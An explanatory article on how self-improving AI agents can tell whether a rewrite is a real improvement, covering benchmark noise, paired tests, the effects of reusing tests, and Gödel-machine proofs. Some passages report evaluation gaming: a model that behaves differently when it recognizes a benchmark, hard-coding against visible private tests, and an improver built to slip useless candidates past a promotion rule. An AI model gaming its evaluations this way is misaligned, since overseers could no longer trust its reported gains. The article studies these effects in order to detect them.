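# How autonomous agents can judge whether they have improved

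## What does it mean for an agent to have improved?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each action. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, searches the files, edits a few of them, runs the tests, and tries something else if the tests fail. Some agents now also edit themselves by rewriting their instructions, adding tools to their code and keeping notes for later tasks. Researchers call this self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement when the agent changes the parts of itself that produce further changes. But an agent that rewrites itself can just as easily get worse, so we need a definition of "better" and a way to measure it to tell whether the agent has improved.

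### What can change in an agent

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as having two parts, the model's weights and a scaffold. The weights are the numbers set by training. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools, and the control logic that determines when to call the model and what to do with its replies. Both parts persist from task to task. An agent also holds temporary state while it works, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, which usually disappears when the task ends.

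An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Changing only the scaffold can shift the score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. Gaps of this size help explain why so many self-improving agents leave their weights alone and edit their scaffolds instead. A scaffold edit is quick, easy to reverse, and sometimes improves results as much as a new model does.

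The distinction between lasting and temporary change also separates self-improvement from ordinary self-correction. Suppose the coding agent notices that it has counted from one instead of zero, and fixes the line. The answer is better, but the agent is unchanged and may well repeat the mistake tomorrow. If it had written a rule into its memory file, tomorrow's run would start from a different agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary, based on what the update changes, regardless of whether the criticism came from the model or an outside tool.

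Most lasting changes to an agent alter the weights, prompts, memory, tools or code that it uses on its tasks. Some alter the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, and a few alter the evaluator and so change what counts as success. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sorts changes this way and adds that retaining a change does not show that it helps. For example, a rule saved in a memory file may be wrong, or it may be right for one codebase and harmful in the next.

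### From proposal to promotion

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle of proposing changes to an agent, testing them, and keeping or dropping each one. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, is a fairly clean example. Its agents do research chores: given some code and a number to push up, such as a model's accuracy, they edit the code until the money runs out. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran the loop on these agents for eight days. Each round had the same steps:

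1. The improver reads earlier versions of the agent together with their grades, and rewrites the code of the current version, the incumbent. The result is a candidate.
2. The candidate works through a fixed set of tasks, with a dollar limit on each that covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running its solutions. It sees a public score as it goes, and hands in one solution per task.
3. The loop grades those solutions on private data and averages the grades.
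4. If the average beats the incumbent's, the candidate takes its place, and the next rewrite starts from there. This replacement is called promotion.

The improver proposed 99 rewrites. Seven won promotion, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

How strongly that rise supports a claim of improvement depends on how the grade was used. A development signal is the score or verdict that a loop uses to choose which changes to keep. An audit is a measurement of the claimed improvement that played no part in those choices. The private grade in AIDE² was a development signal because it was used to pick the winners, even though it was hidden from each agent while it worked. The audit came afterwards, on four outside benchmarks that had never influenced the run.

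An audit needs held-out tasks, which nobody has used to propose, select or tune any change. Chen and colleagues also ask that the audit's grader not share the systematic errors of the grader that guided development. If the same model does both jobs and scores long answers higher, new tasks will not expose this bias. Without an audit, a loop may accumulate false promotions, where a candidate replaces the incumbent without being better on the tasks that matter.

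### Improvement as a difference between two averages

Call the incumbent A and the candidate B. Choose a distribution of tasks D, a scoring rule r and a budget b for each task. The value of an agent is then its expected score:

V(A) = the expected value of r(A, x), for tasks x drawn from D, at budget b

B is an improvement on A when V(B) − V(A) is positive. Chen and colleagues use nearly this definition, as does *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). V is an expectation over both the draw of the task and the agent's own variability, since the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Nobody can observe V directly, so an agent has to infer the sign of the difference from an average over a finite number of attempts.

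The definition is relative to D, r and b, and a different choice of these can reverse the verdict. B may be better at Python and worse at Java, or better with ten dollars to spend and worse with one. Wu and colleagues point out that it can also be unclear whether the agent is adopting a trained model or the recipe that produced it. Evidence that one trained model beats another on fresh examples does not show that its training recipe will win again on the next run, so an agent that adopts the recipe needs evidence from several runs.

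An agent's score can rise after it rewrites its scaffold even if the rewrite contributes nothing. For example, a coding agent gets 100 bugs, half of them easy and half hard. In one attempt it fixes 90% of the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones, so its expected score is 60. It then rewrites its scaffold, takes on another 100 bugs, and scores 70.

The model may have changed between the two batches. If the provider swapped in a newer one, the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, did improve, but not because of the rewrite. The effect can be much larger than ten points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one unchanged scaffold went from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4 on a software-repair benchmark, though both models are now old. The remedy is to run the new model in the old scaffold too.

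Perhaps the rewrite made the agent use more computation. Suppose the new version attempts every bug twice and keeps whichever attempt passes the tests. Given two independent attempts and tests that recognize a correct fix, the old agent would solve 99% of the easy bugs and 51% of the hard ones, for an expected score of 75. With equal computation, then, the new version is probably worse than the old one. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison routine in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. If an evolved scaffold makes ten times as many model calls, they run the original ten times and combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. In 21 settings with statistically significant gains, extra computation explained 14% of the gain on average, but it explained the whole gain for one model on a test of creative association.

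Perhaps the second batch was easier. With 67 easy bugs and 33 hard ones, the old agent would have scored 70 without a rewrite. Giving both versions the same tasks removes this possibility.

The agent may also have been lucky. If the unchanged agent runs twice on the original 100 bugs, its second score will beat its first by ten or more about 4% of the time. This matters in a loop that tries dozens of rewrites, because each one is another chance for a lucky gain.

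### Five claims about a self-improving agent

"The agent improved itself" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims:

- A better product: the final agent scores higher than the starting agent on held-out tasks, at the same budget.
- Accumulation: audited performance rises from one retained version to the next.
- Repeatability: the whole loop, rerun from the same start, produces gains again.
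- A better improver: given the same starting agent and the same budget, a later improver produces a better successor than an earlier one does, which is what a swap test checks.
- Compounding: the gains in the improver themselves grow over time.

One of these kinds of improvement can occur without another. A loop can deliver a better product every time it runs, even if the product's quality rises and falls during the run. An improver can get better while the agent's scores stall because the agent is already near its benchmark's maximum score. Conversely, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a successor may score higher only because it began from a stronger system.

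The evidence from AIDE² is stronger for some claims than for others. Its final agent beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks, which is good evidence of a better product. It is less clear that improvements accumulated, because a version from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the four. Two more complete runs promoted two and four rewrites, which is an encouraging sign for repeatability, though promotions are based on the development signal. The eight-day run could not show that improvers were getting better, because its improver was a separate agent that Weco's engineers had built by hand, and it did not change during the run.

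### The strictest standard: proof

The discussion so far treats improvement as a quantity to estimate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets a stricter standard. It presents a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its code also contains axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial program, whatever its designer knows about the environment, the resources each computation uses, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that switching to one of them now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Once it finds such a proof, if there is still time to act on it,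 the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later, so a proof that switching is better also proves that it is better than waiting. From this Schmidhuber derives his global optimality theorem: relative to the axioms, the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good only locally. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that the present one makes possible, so the utility calculation already covers whether the machine has become better at improving itself. V(B) − V(A) is a much narrower comparison than the Gödel machine's, since it compares two agents on a set of tasks rather than two entire futures.

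Schmidhuber himself states that this standard requires the machine to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements may be unprovable because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Others would take longer to prove than the machine has. In 2006 he acknowledged, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, that no practical implementation existed yet.

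Language models make the proofs harder still. An extra tool seems likely to help a coding agent, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a coding agent that validates its rewrites on benchmarks, that a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. No usable set of axioms predicts how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new paragraph in its prompt. The obstacle is obtaining the model and the proof, not uncertainty itself, since Schmidhuber's formalism allows for probabilities, as Wu and colleagues point out. Practical systems therefore run the candidate and look at the results. Schmidhuber's own earlier self-modifying learners did much the same, measuring reward as they went and undoing changes that were not followed by a lasting acceleration in reward.

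### What tests give up

Testing cannot make an agent certain that a change is an improvement, because a useless change can score well on a sample by chance. Wu and colleagues give a procedure that, under stated conditions, keeps the probability of ever adopting a non-improving change below a level the user picks in advance. This guarantee covers only the declared score on the declared tasks. It does not extend to the agent's whole future with and without the change, or show that adopting the change was preferable to waiting for a better one.

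Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in full generality, no automatic check can accept every improvement and nothing else. They define a gate as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. For any gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to err up to a third of the time.

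The candidate in this proof is contrived, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a test suite is wrong about ordinary rewrites. It does show that every gate must either miss some improvements or accept some bad changes. The Gödel machine misses improvements that it cannot prove. A test-based loop also misses some improvements, and it accepts some bad changes. Moser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by capping the length of each test and the number of proposals. A gate can then be perfectly reliable about the capped score, but they also construct a chain of updates in which the capped score rises at every step while the true score falls.

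An agent that cannot prove it has improved can use four main kinds of evidence. Benchmark scores come from a fixed set of tasks and a grader that marks each attempt. An agent can also produce its own verdicts, either with tests that it writes or with a judge, a model that grades outputs in place of an executable test or a person. It can search its transcripts, the full records of what it read, wrote and did during a run and what came back, for the causes of failure. It can also keep stored reflections, which are lessons that it writes down after one task and reads again on later ones. Rewriting many such notes into fewer, more general lessons is called consolidation. An agent can base promotion directly on scores and verdicts. It more often uses transcripts and reflections to decide what to change, and the effect of the change must still be measured.

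## What does a higher benchmark score show?

Many self-improvement loops use a benchmark score to decide which rewrites to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful case to examine in detail because Zhang and colleagues published its selection rule, task lists and costs.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine uses scores

The system begins with one simple coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other can only view or overwrite whole files. Every later version is a rewrite of an earlier one, and an archive stores all the versions that still work.

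Each iteration starts by drawing a parent from the archive at random. A version's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the fraction of benchmark tasks the version solved, and n is the number of working children it has. A higher score raises the weight, and more children lower it. A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. A version that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are about equally likely to become parents.

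A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, the patch it submitted and the benchmark's private tests. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request, which the parent implements in its own codebase. Showing o1 the private tests makes it possible to hard-code answers, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or the modified code.

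The child then takes the benchmark in stages. It first tries 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real issues from Python projects. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 tasks cost about $350.

Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, which was true of about half of the rewrites. It does not have to beat its parent and does not replace it. A version's score affects only its odds of becoming a parent and the choice of the final agent, so a low-scoring version can still have descendants. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored below their own parents. A variant of the system that always rewrote the top scorer reached 39.7%, and one that kept only the latest working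 version reached 23.0%.

The full system reached 50.0% after 80 iterations, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks by having its best version so far write the next one. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists higher scores for later self-improving agents, 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, though with different models.

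On the small set of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose only 16.5 points. The starting agent did equally well on both, so the small set was no easier for it. Much of the 7.5-point difference probably comes from picking the best of many versions on the same few tasks, a problem that grows each time a test is reused.

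### One comparison on fresh tasks

Leave the search aside and take the simplest case, in which one candidate meets the incumbent on held-out tasks. The scores still depend on which tasks the sample happens to contain. An agent that would solve a fraction p of all tasks in the long run will score somewhat above or below p on a random sample of n. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

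SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 50%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points with 60 tasks, 3.5 with 200 and 2.2 with 500. About 95% of sample success rates fall within two standard errors of the true rate.

By this measure, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 40% threshold is loose. An agent with a true success rate of 35% would score above it on 60 random tasks about one time in six. But the rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be sampling error.

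Zhang and colleagues also ran each evolved agent on the benchmark its search had never used, so this test is a real audit. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, and that gap is again too large to be chance. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. If both figures come from the 200-task set, the difference is nine tasks, or 4.5 points, with a standard error of about four points, which is weak evidence by itself.

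The formula assumes that the tasks are sampled independently from the work that matters. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks in this experiment all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, and the next 140 add only one more, astropy. A rewrite that happens to suit Django's test runner could improve results on many Django tasks at once, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The formula also doesn't account for whether fixing such bugs resembles the agent's real work.

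Giving both versions the same tasks removes much of the sampling error. Suppose the incumbent solves 250 of 500 tasks and the candidate solves 265. If each had been tested on a separate random sample of 500, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 percentage points, and a gain of 3 points would be weak evidence of improvement. With shared tasks, those that both versions solve or both fail cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other fails.

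Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn this into an exact test. Call a task a win if only the candidate solves it, and a loss if only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better, each disagreement goes its way with a probability of at most one half. The p-value of the one-sided sign test is therefore the probability of getting at least that many heads in a series of fair coin flips, one for each disagreement. Here are two ways in which the score could rise from 250 to 265:

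| | Both solve | Wins | Losses | Neither solves | p-value | 95% range for the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many disagreements | 220 | 45 | 30 | 205 | about 0.05 | −0.4 to 6.4 points |
| Few disagreements | 245 | 20 | 5 | 230 | about 0.002 | 1.1 to 4.9 points |

Both rows show a gain of 15 tasks, but the second is much stronger evidence of improvement. A fair coin lands heads at least 45 times in 75 flips about one time in twenty, and at least 20 times in 25 flips about one time in five hundred. An agent that saves only its total score cannot tell these cases apart, so it should save the result of every task.

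Even if an agent promotes only candidates that pass a test at the 0.05 level, more than a third of its promotions can be false. Suppose that one rewrite in ten helps, and that the test accepts 80% of the helpful rewrites and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 100 rewrites, the agent would accept, on average, 8 helpful ones and 4.5 useless ones. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that the candidate has a 95% chance of being better. This example assumes fresh tasks for every test, and reusing tasks, which is Sun and colleagues' main subject, makes false promotions more common.

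### Running the same version twice

Some of the 75 disagreements in the first row may be unrelated to the rewrite. If an agent solves a task half the time, two attempts by the same version will give different results half the time. In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

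Repeated runs average this noise away. If both versions attempt each of n tasks k times, the standard error of the measured gain satisfies

SE² = (T + R / k) / n

T is the variance across tasks in the rewrite's true effect on the success rate. R is the variance of the difference between one attempt by each version on the same task, averaged over tasks. More attempts at each task shrink only the second term. Once that term is small, the agent learns almost nothing more from rerunning the old tasks and needs new ones.

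Repeated runs also help explain losses. If the candidate fails the same 30 tasks on every run while the incumbent keeps solving them, the rewrite has broken something. If the losses fall on different tasks each time, they are mostly noise.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how large the noise is in practice. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. The score of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next word. They conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

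They recommend calculating the number of runs in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ points with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about 12.4 σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 1.5 points, each version needs four runs for a 3-point gain, seven for 2 points and 28 for 1 point. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a tool, SWE-Pruner, that raised a score from 70.6% to 72.0%. At the same noise level, detecting a gain of that size would take about fifteen runs of each version. These run counts account only for noise between runs on one set of tasks, and it is also uncertain how far the gain extends to other tasks.

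Repeated benchmark runs are expensive. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's 2025 prices, running two versions seven times each on 500 tasks would have cost about $41,000, compared with about $22,000 for the entire 80-iteration search.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value does not make a comparison of single scores reliable. The sign test allows for luck that affects each task separately, since that luck produces losses as well as wins. It does not allow for conditions that affect a whole run, such as an overloaded server that makes many tasks time out. If the server was overloaded only during the incumbent's run, the candidate will look better on dozens of tasks at once. The same source also warns that the spread Bjarnason and colleagues found is not a universal constant. An agent should measure its own spread and alternate runs of the two versions so that bad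 conditions affect both.

The most detailed study of repeated runs is from October 2026. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks: estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, finding promoter regions in DNA, predicting how RNA folds, and answering astronomy questions. For each task the agent had access to a published specialist model and had to work out how to run it. The researchers varied five things:

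- how much the agent knew about the specialist model, from nothing to a full recipe
- whether it reasoned between steps, and whether it kept that reasoning
- how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer
- its time limit, from 5 to 20 minutes
- the size of its language model

These choices give 432 configurations per task, and each ran five times, for 8,640 runs in all. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished on some runs and ran out of time on others.

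Wiedmann and colleagues estimated how reliable a single score is by pooling the three tasks on which the specialist beats the agent's own model, keeping only the runs that did clearly better than a trivial answer. Differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores, and variation between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 54%. The reliability of a single run, r, is therefore 0.46, and averaging n runs raises it to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Reliability reaches 0.8, a common threshold, at 4.7 runs, so they advise running each configuration about five times. When every finished run is included, reaching 0.8 takes 6.2 runs.

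Five runs may be too few for a self-improvement loop. The configurations in this study differed greatly, since some agents had the full recipe and others had no help at all, whereas a candidate in a loop usually differs from its incumbent by one edit. Results on the astronomy questions suggest that such similar versions may need more runs. Nearly all agents there relied on the same weak specialist, the configurations barely differed in score, and the required number of runs rose to 54.

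Wiedmann and colleagues did not score unfinished runs, which suits their purpose. But with their smallest model, a longer time limit let more runs finish and lowered the average score, partly because weak runs that used to time out now counted. A loop that averages only finished runs could reject a helpful rewrite for the same reason. Counting unfinished tasks as failures avoids this.

### The test setup is part of the score

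Repeated runs make a score precise for one set of conditions, but other conditions can give a very different number. Zhang and colleagues moved their evolved scaffolds to models that had not powered the scored runs during the search:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
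| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

They read both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench rows support this, though the size of the gain varies fourfold. The Polyglot rows give it little support, since a gain of about one point could easily be noise. An agent that receives a new model should therefore retest its old improvements.

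The way a test handles memory can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, run by the ARC Prize organization. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep from one move to the next, while a setup adapted to OpenAI's models preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one for $19,000. In November 2026, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

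OpenAI had complained about this in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site The Decoder reported that the model had scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings makes the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, but for different purposes. A common setup suits a ranking of models from different companies. An agent checking whether it has improved should test itself in the setup where it will work and, above all, use the same setup for both versions. If it tested the incumbent in the standard setup and the candidate in the adapted one, it could record a 30-point gain without having improved.

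A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanied the release, describes increased signs of such recognition. These signs do not prove that the scores changed. But if a coding agent runs extra checks whenever a repository looks like a benchmark, its score will overstate how carefully it works for ordinary users.

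Pairing does not reliably remove the effect of test recognition. If both versions recognize the test and respond in the same way, much of the effect cancels out when their scores are compared. It does not cancel out if the rewrite changes how the agent responds to tests, for example by adding a prompt that mentions the grader. One check is to remove the benchmark's name and usual wording from the tasks, mix them with ordinary requests, and see whether the gain remains.

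### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To credit a gain to a rewrite, an agent has to test the old and new versions with the same model, tasks, budget, outside tools and grader. A tool that the rewrite adds counts as part of the new version, but internet access or a faster machine does not.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly. Agents try to improve the training algorithms in ten research repositories. An agent has four hours on one GPU to study and edit the code, guided by a proxy score that takes little compute. It then submits only the source code, so no weights or saved results carry over. The researchers run that code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could never query.

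Chi and colleagues also run the repository's original code on the same hardware as the new model, with the same time limit, data and evaluator, so the source code is the only planned difference. They do this instead of using a published number as the baseline, because that number might come from different hardware or a different evaluation. In this comparison, 124 of 290 attempts did worse than the original code. The design is weaker as an audit on some tasks, where the proxy score uses data from the same collection as the final evaluation, so the final examples are not always new to the agent. Equal conditions also do not remove luck, so a narrow win still needs repeated runs.

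The Darwin Gödel Machine meets most of these conditions in its main experiment, where the model, the tasks and the grader stayed the same but the budget changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent. One rewrite in the winning SWE-bench lineage lets the agent start over, up to three attempts in all, when its patch is empty or changes only test files. Other rewrites have the agent make several attempts and use a model to pick the best.

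SICA ranks versions of its agent by a utility that gives half the weight to the benchmark score, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed. The version that reached 53% on SWE-bench cost an average of $2.20 per problem across all of SICA's benchmarks, compared with $1.91 for the starting agent, and took slightly less time. Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain may come from its extra spending. Comparing its agents at equal computation, as Ding and colleagues do, would show how much.

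## What goes wrong when the same test is used again and again?

Even careful comparisons between versions can mislead an agent that makes hundreds of them on the same tasks. New tasks are expensive to write and grade, so many self-improvement loops test every candidate on the same ones. As the run goes on, the loop is more likely to have promoted a candidate that was only lucky, and the candidates begin to fit those particular tasks.

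### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three sources. The first is choosing among several candidates in a single round. Suppose a loop writes eight candidates and tests them all. Even if all eight are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the loop will pick the luckiest. If their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true success rate. On a 500-task test with a true success rate of 50%, that is 3.2 percentage points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

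Testing over many rounds can also lead an agent to promote useless candidates. With a test at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one useless candidate has passed can reach 51% after 14 have been tested, and an average of ten could pass if 200 are tested. Using fresh tasks in every round would not prevent this, because each test has its own chance of error. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of planned tests.

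The last source is specific to reuse, because earlier results on the same tasks shape the later candidates. Suppose a coding agent's test happens to contain many bugs in date formatting. A rewrite with extra instructions about dates scores well, the loop promotes it, and the improver proposes more rewrites of the same kind. Each one fits these 500 tasks a little better without making the agent better at its real work. A Bonferroni correction does not account for this, because it assumes that the choice of candidates did not depend on the test tasks.

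Hiding the scores does not fully solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues construct an improver that sees only whether the loop promotes each candidate, but still defeats a class of promotion rules if their thresholds rise too slowly. Each candidate combines a small genuine improvement with a random trait that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others. The improver chooses the size of the genuine improvement so that the candidate passes only if the trait happens to do well on this test. Each promoted candidate is a genuine improvement, but its promotion also reveals that its trait suits the test. The improver then submits a candidate whose only change is to add all the collected traits again. If 25 traits each score one standard error above zero, together they score five standard errors above zero, so this candidate passes easily without being any better.

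### A loop in which nothing helps

Chen and colleagues calculate how much apparent progress luck alone can produce. In their null loop, every proposal is exactly as good as the starting agent. The loop scores the starting agent and N proposals on a development test, and promotes a proposal whenever its score is higher than the incumbent's recorded score.

A promotion in this loop is simply a new record. Among i equally good versions, the latest is as likely to hold any rank as any other, so it has the highest score with probability 1/i. The starting agent sets the first record, and the expected number of promotions is therefore

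1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Suppose an agent tests N proposals that make no real difference and promotes each one that beats the highest score so far. If the scoring errors are independent and identically distributed, it will promote an average of 2.9 proposals out of 25, 4.2 out of 99 and 6.5 out of 1,000. The apparent gain also grows with N, because the final agent holds the highest of N + 1 scores. For 99 proposals and normally distributed errors, the expected gain is 2.51 standard errors, or 5.6 percentage points on a 500-task test with a 50% success rate. An unbiased audit would show no gain on average.

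AIDE² promoted seven of its 99 proposals, but about one null loop in nine would promote at least that many out of 99. The number of promotions is therefore much weaker evidence that AIDE² improved than the audit on outside benchmarks is.

The calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent, as if each version took its own random sample of tasks. Real loops usually give all versions the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If every version passed and failed the same tasks, all the scores would tie and the loop would promote nothing. If any two versions disagree on 75 of the 500 tasks, the correlation between their errors is 0.7, and the apparent gain falls from 5.6 points to about 3.1. With 25 disagreements, the gain falls to about 1.8. The expected number of promotions stays near 4.2 in both cases, apart from the effect of ties.

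Other features of real loops make the problem worse. If an agent's results vary from run to run and the loop retests the current version every round instead of keeping its record score, nearly half of the useless proposals can win. Candidates built on a promoted version also inherit its lucky fit to the test and may add to it. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the null loop as a reference point, not as a limit on how wrong a real loop can be.

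A null control tests how prone a loop is to accepting false improvements, by running the loop again with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 17 report a null control, and 17 use a promotion rule that allows for noise. In 14, the reported result comes from tasks that were also used in selecting what to report.

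### How REUSE keeps a reused test valid

Sun and colleagues propose a promotion procedure called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It lets a loop query one fixed test throughout a run while limiting the chance of any false promotion. The improver has unrestricted access to separate development data, but it learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted on the fixed test, and never sees that test's scores or task results.

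In each round, REUSE compares every candidate with the incumbent using the paired sign test described earlier. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The unusual part is the threshold. At round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives an error budget of

δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

Here α is the permitted chance of any error in the whole run. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in promotion. The weights w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) spread α over the possible round numbers and promotion counts, and each set of weights adds up to 1 however long the run lasts. In the experiments, half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

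Dividing by C(t − 1, p) × K^p accounts for candidates shaped by earlier results. If the improver's random choices are fixed, one could in principle list, before anyone draws the test tasks, every candidate it would propose after every possible series of decisions. With one candidate per round, 36 series have two promotions in the first nine rounds. Each series determines an incumbent and a tenth candidate, and neither can depend on tasks that nobody has drawn yet. An ordinary sign test is therefore valid for each pair.

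The actual run follows only one of these histories, and the test tasks help determine which. REUSE sets aside part of its error budget for each history, so it does not matter which one occurs. The budgets sum to at most α over all rounds, histories and candidates, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

This argument works only if the number of possible histories is small. A score on a 500-task test can take 501 values, so nine rounds of scores allow about 2 × 10²⁴ histories instead of 36. Dividing an error budget among that many histories would rule out most real improvements.

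Even with yes-or-no feedback, the budget shrinks quickly. Sun and colleagues show that, on a large test, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which candidate and incumbent disagree. For α = 0.05, one candidate per round and disagreement on 15% of tasks, the two formulas give:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Error budget δ | Detectable gain, 500 tasks | Detectable gain, 5,000 tasks |
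|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0125 | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.00023 | 7.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 2 | 36 | 0.000001 | 9.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | about 72 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 14.4 points | 4.6 points |

The earlier example candidate, which wins 20 tasks and loses 5, has a p-value of about 0.002. It would pass in round 1, where the sign test's half of the budget is 0.00625. It would fail in round 10 after two promotions, when a candidate with 25 disagreements would have to win all of them to pass. On a 500-task benchmark, the size of SWE-bench Verified, REUSE would miss most of the gains that a single edit is likely to bring.

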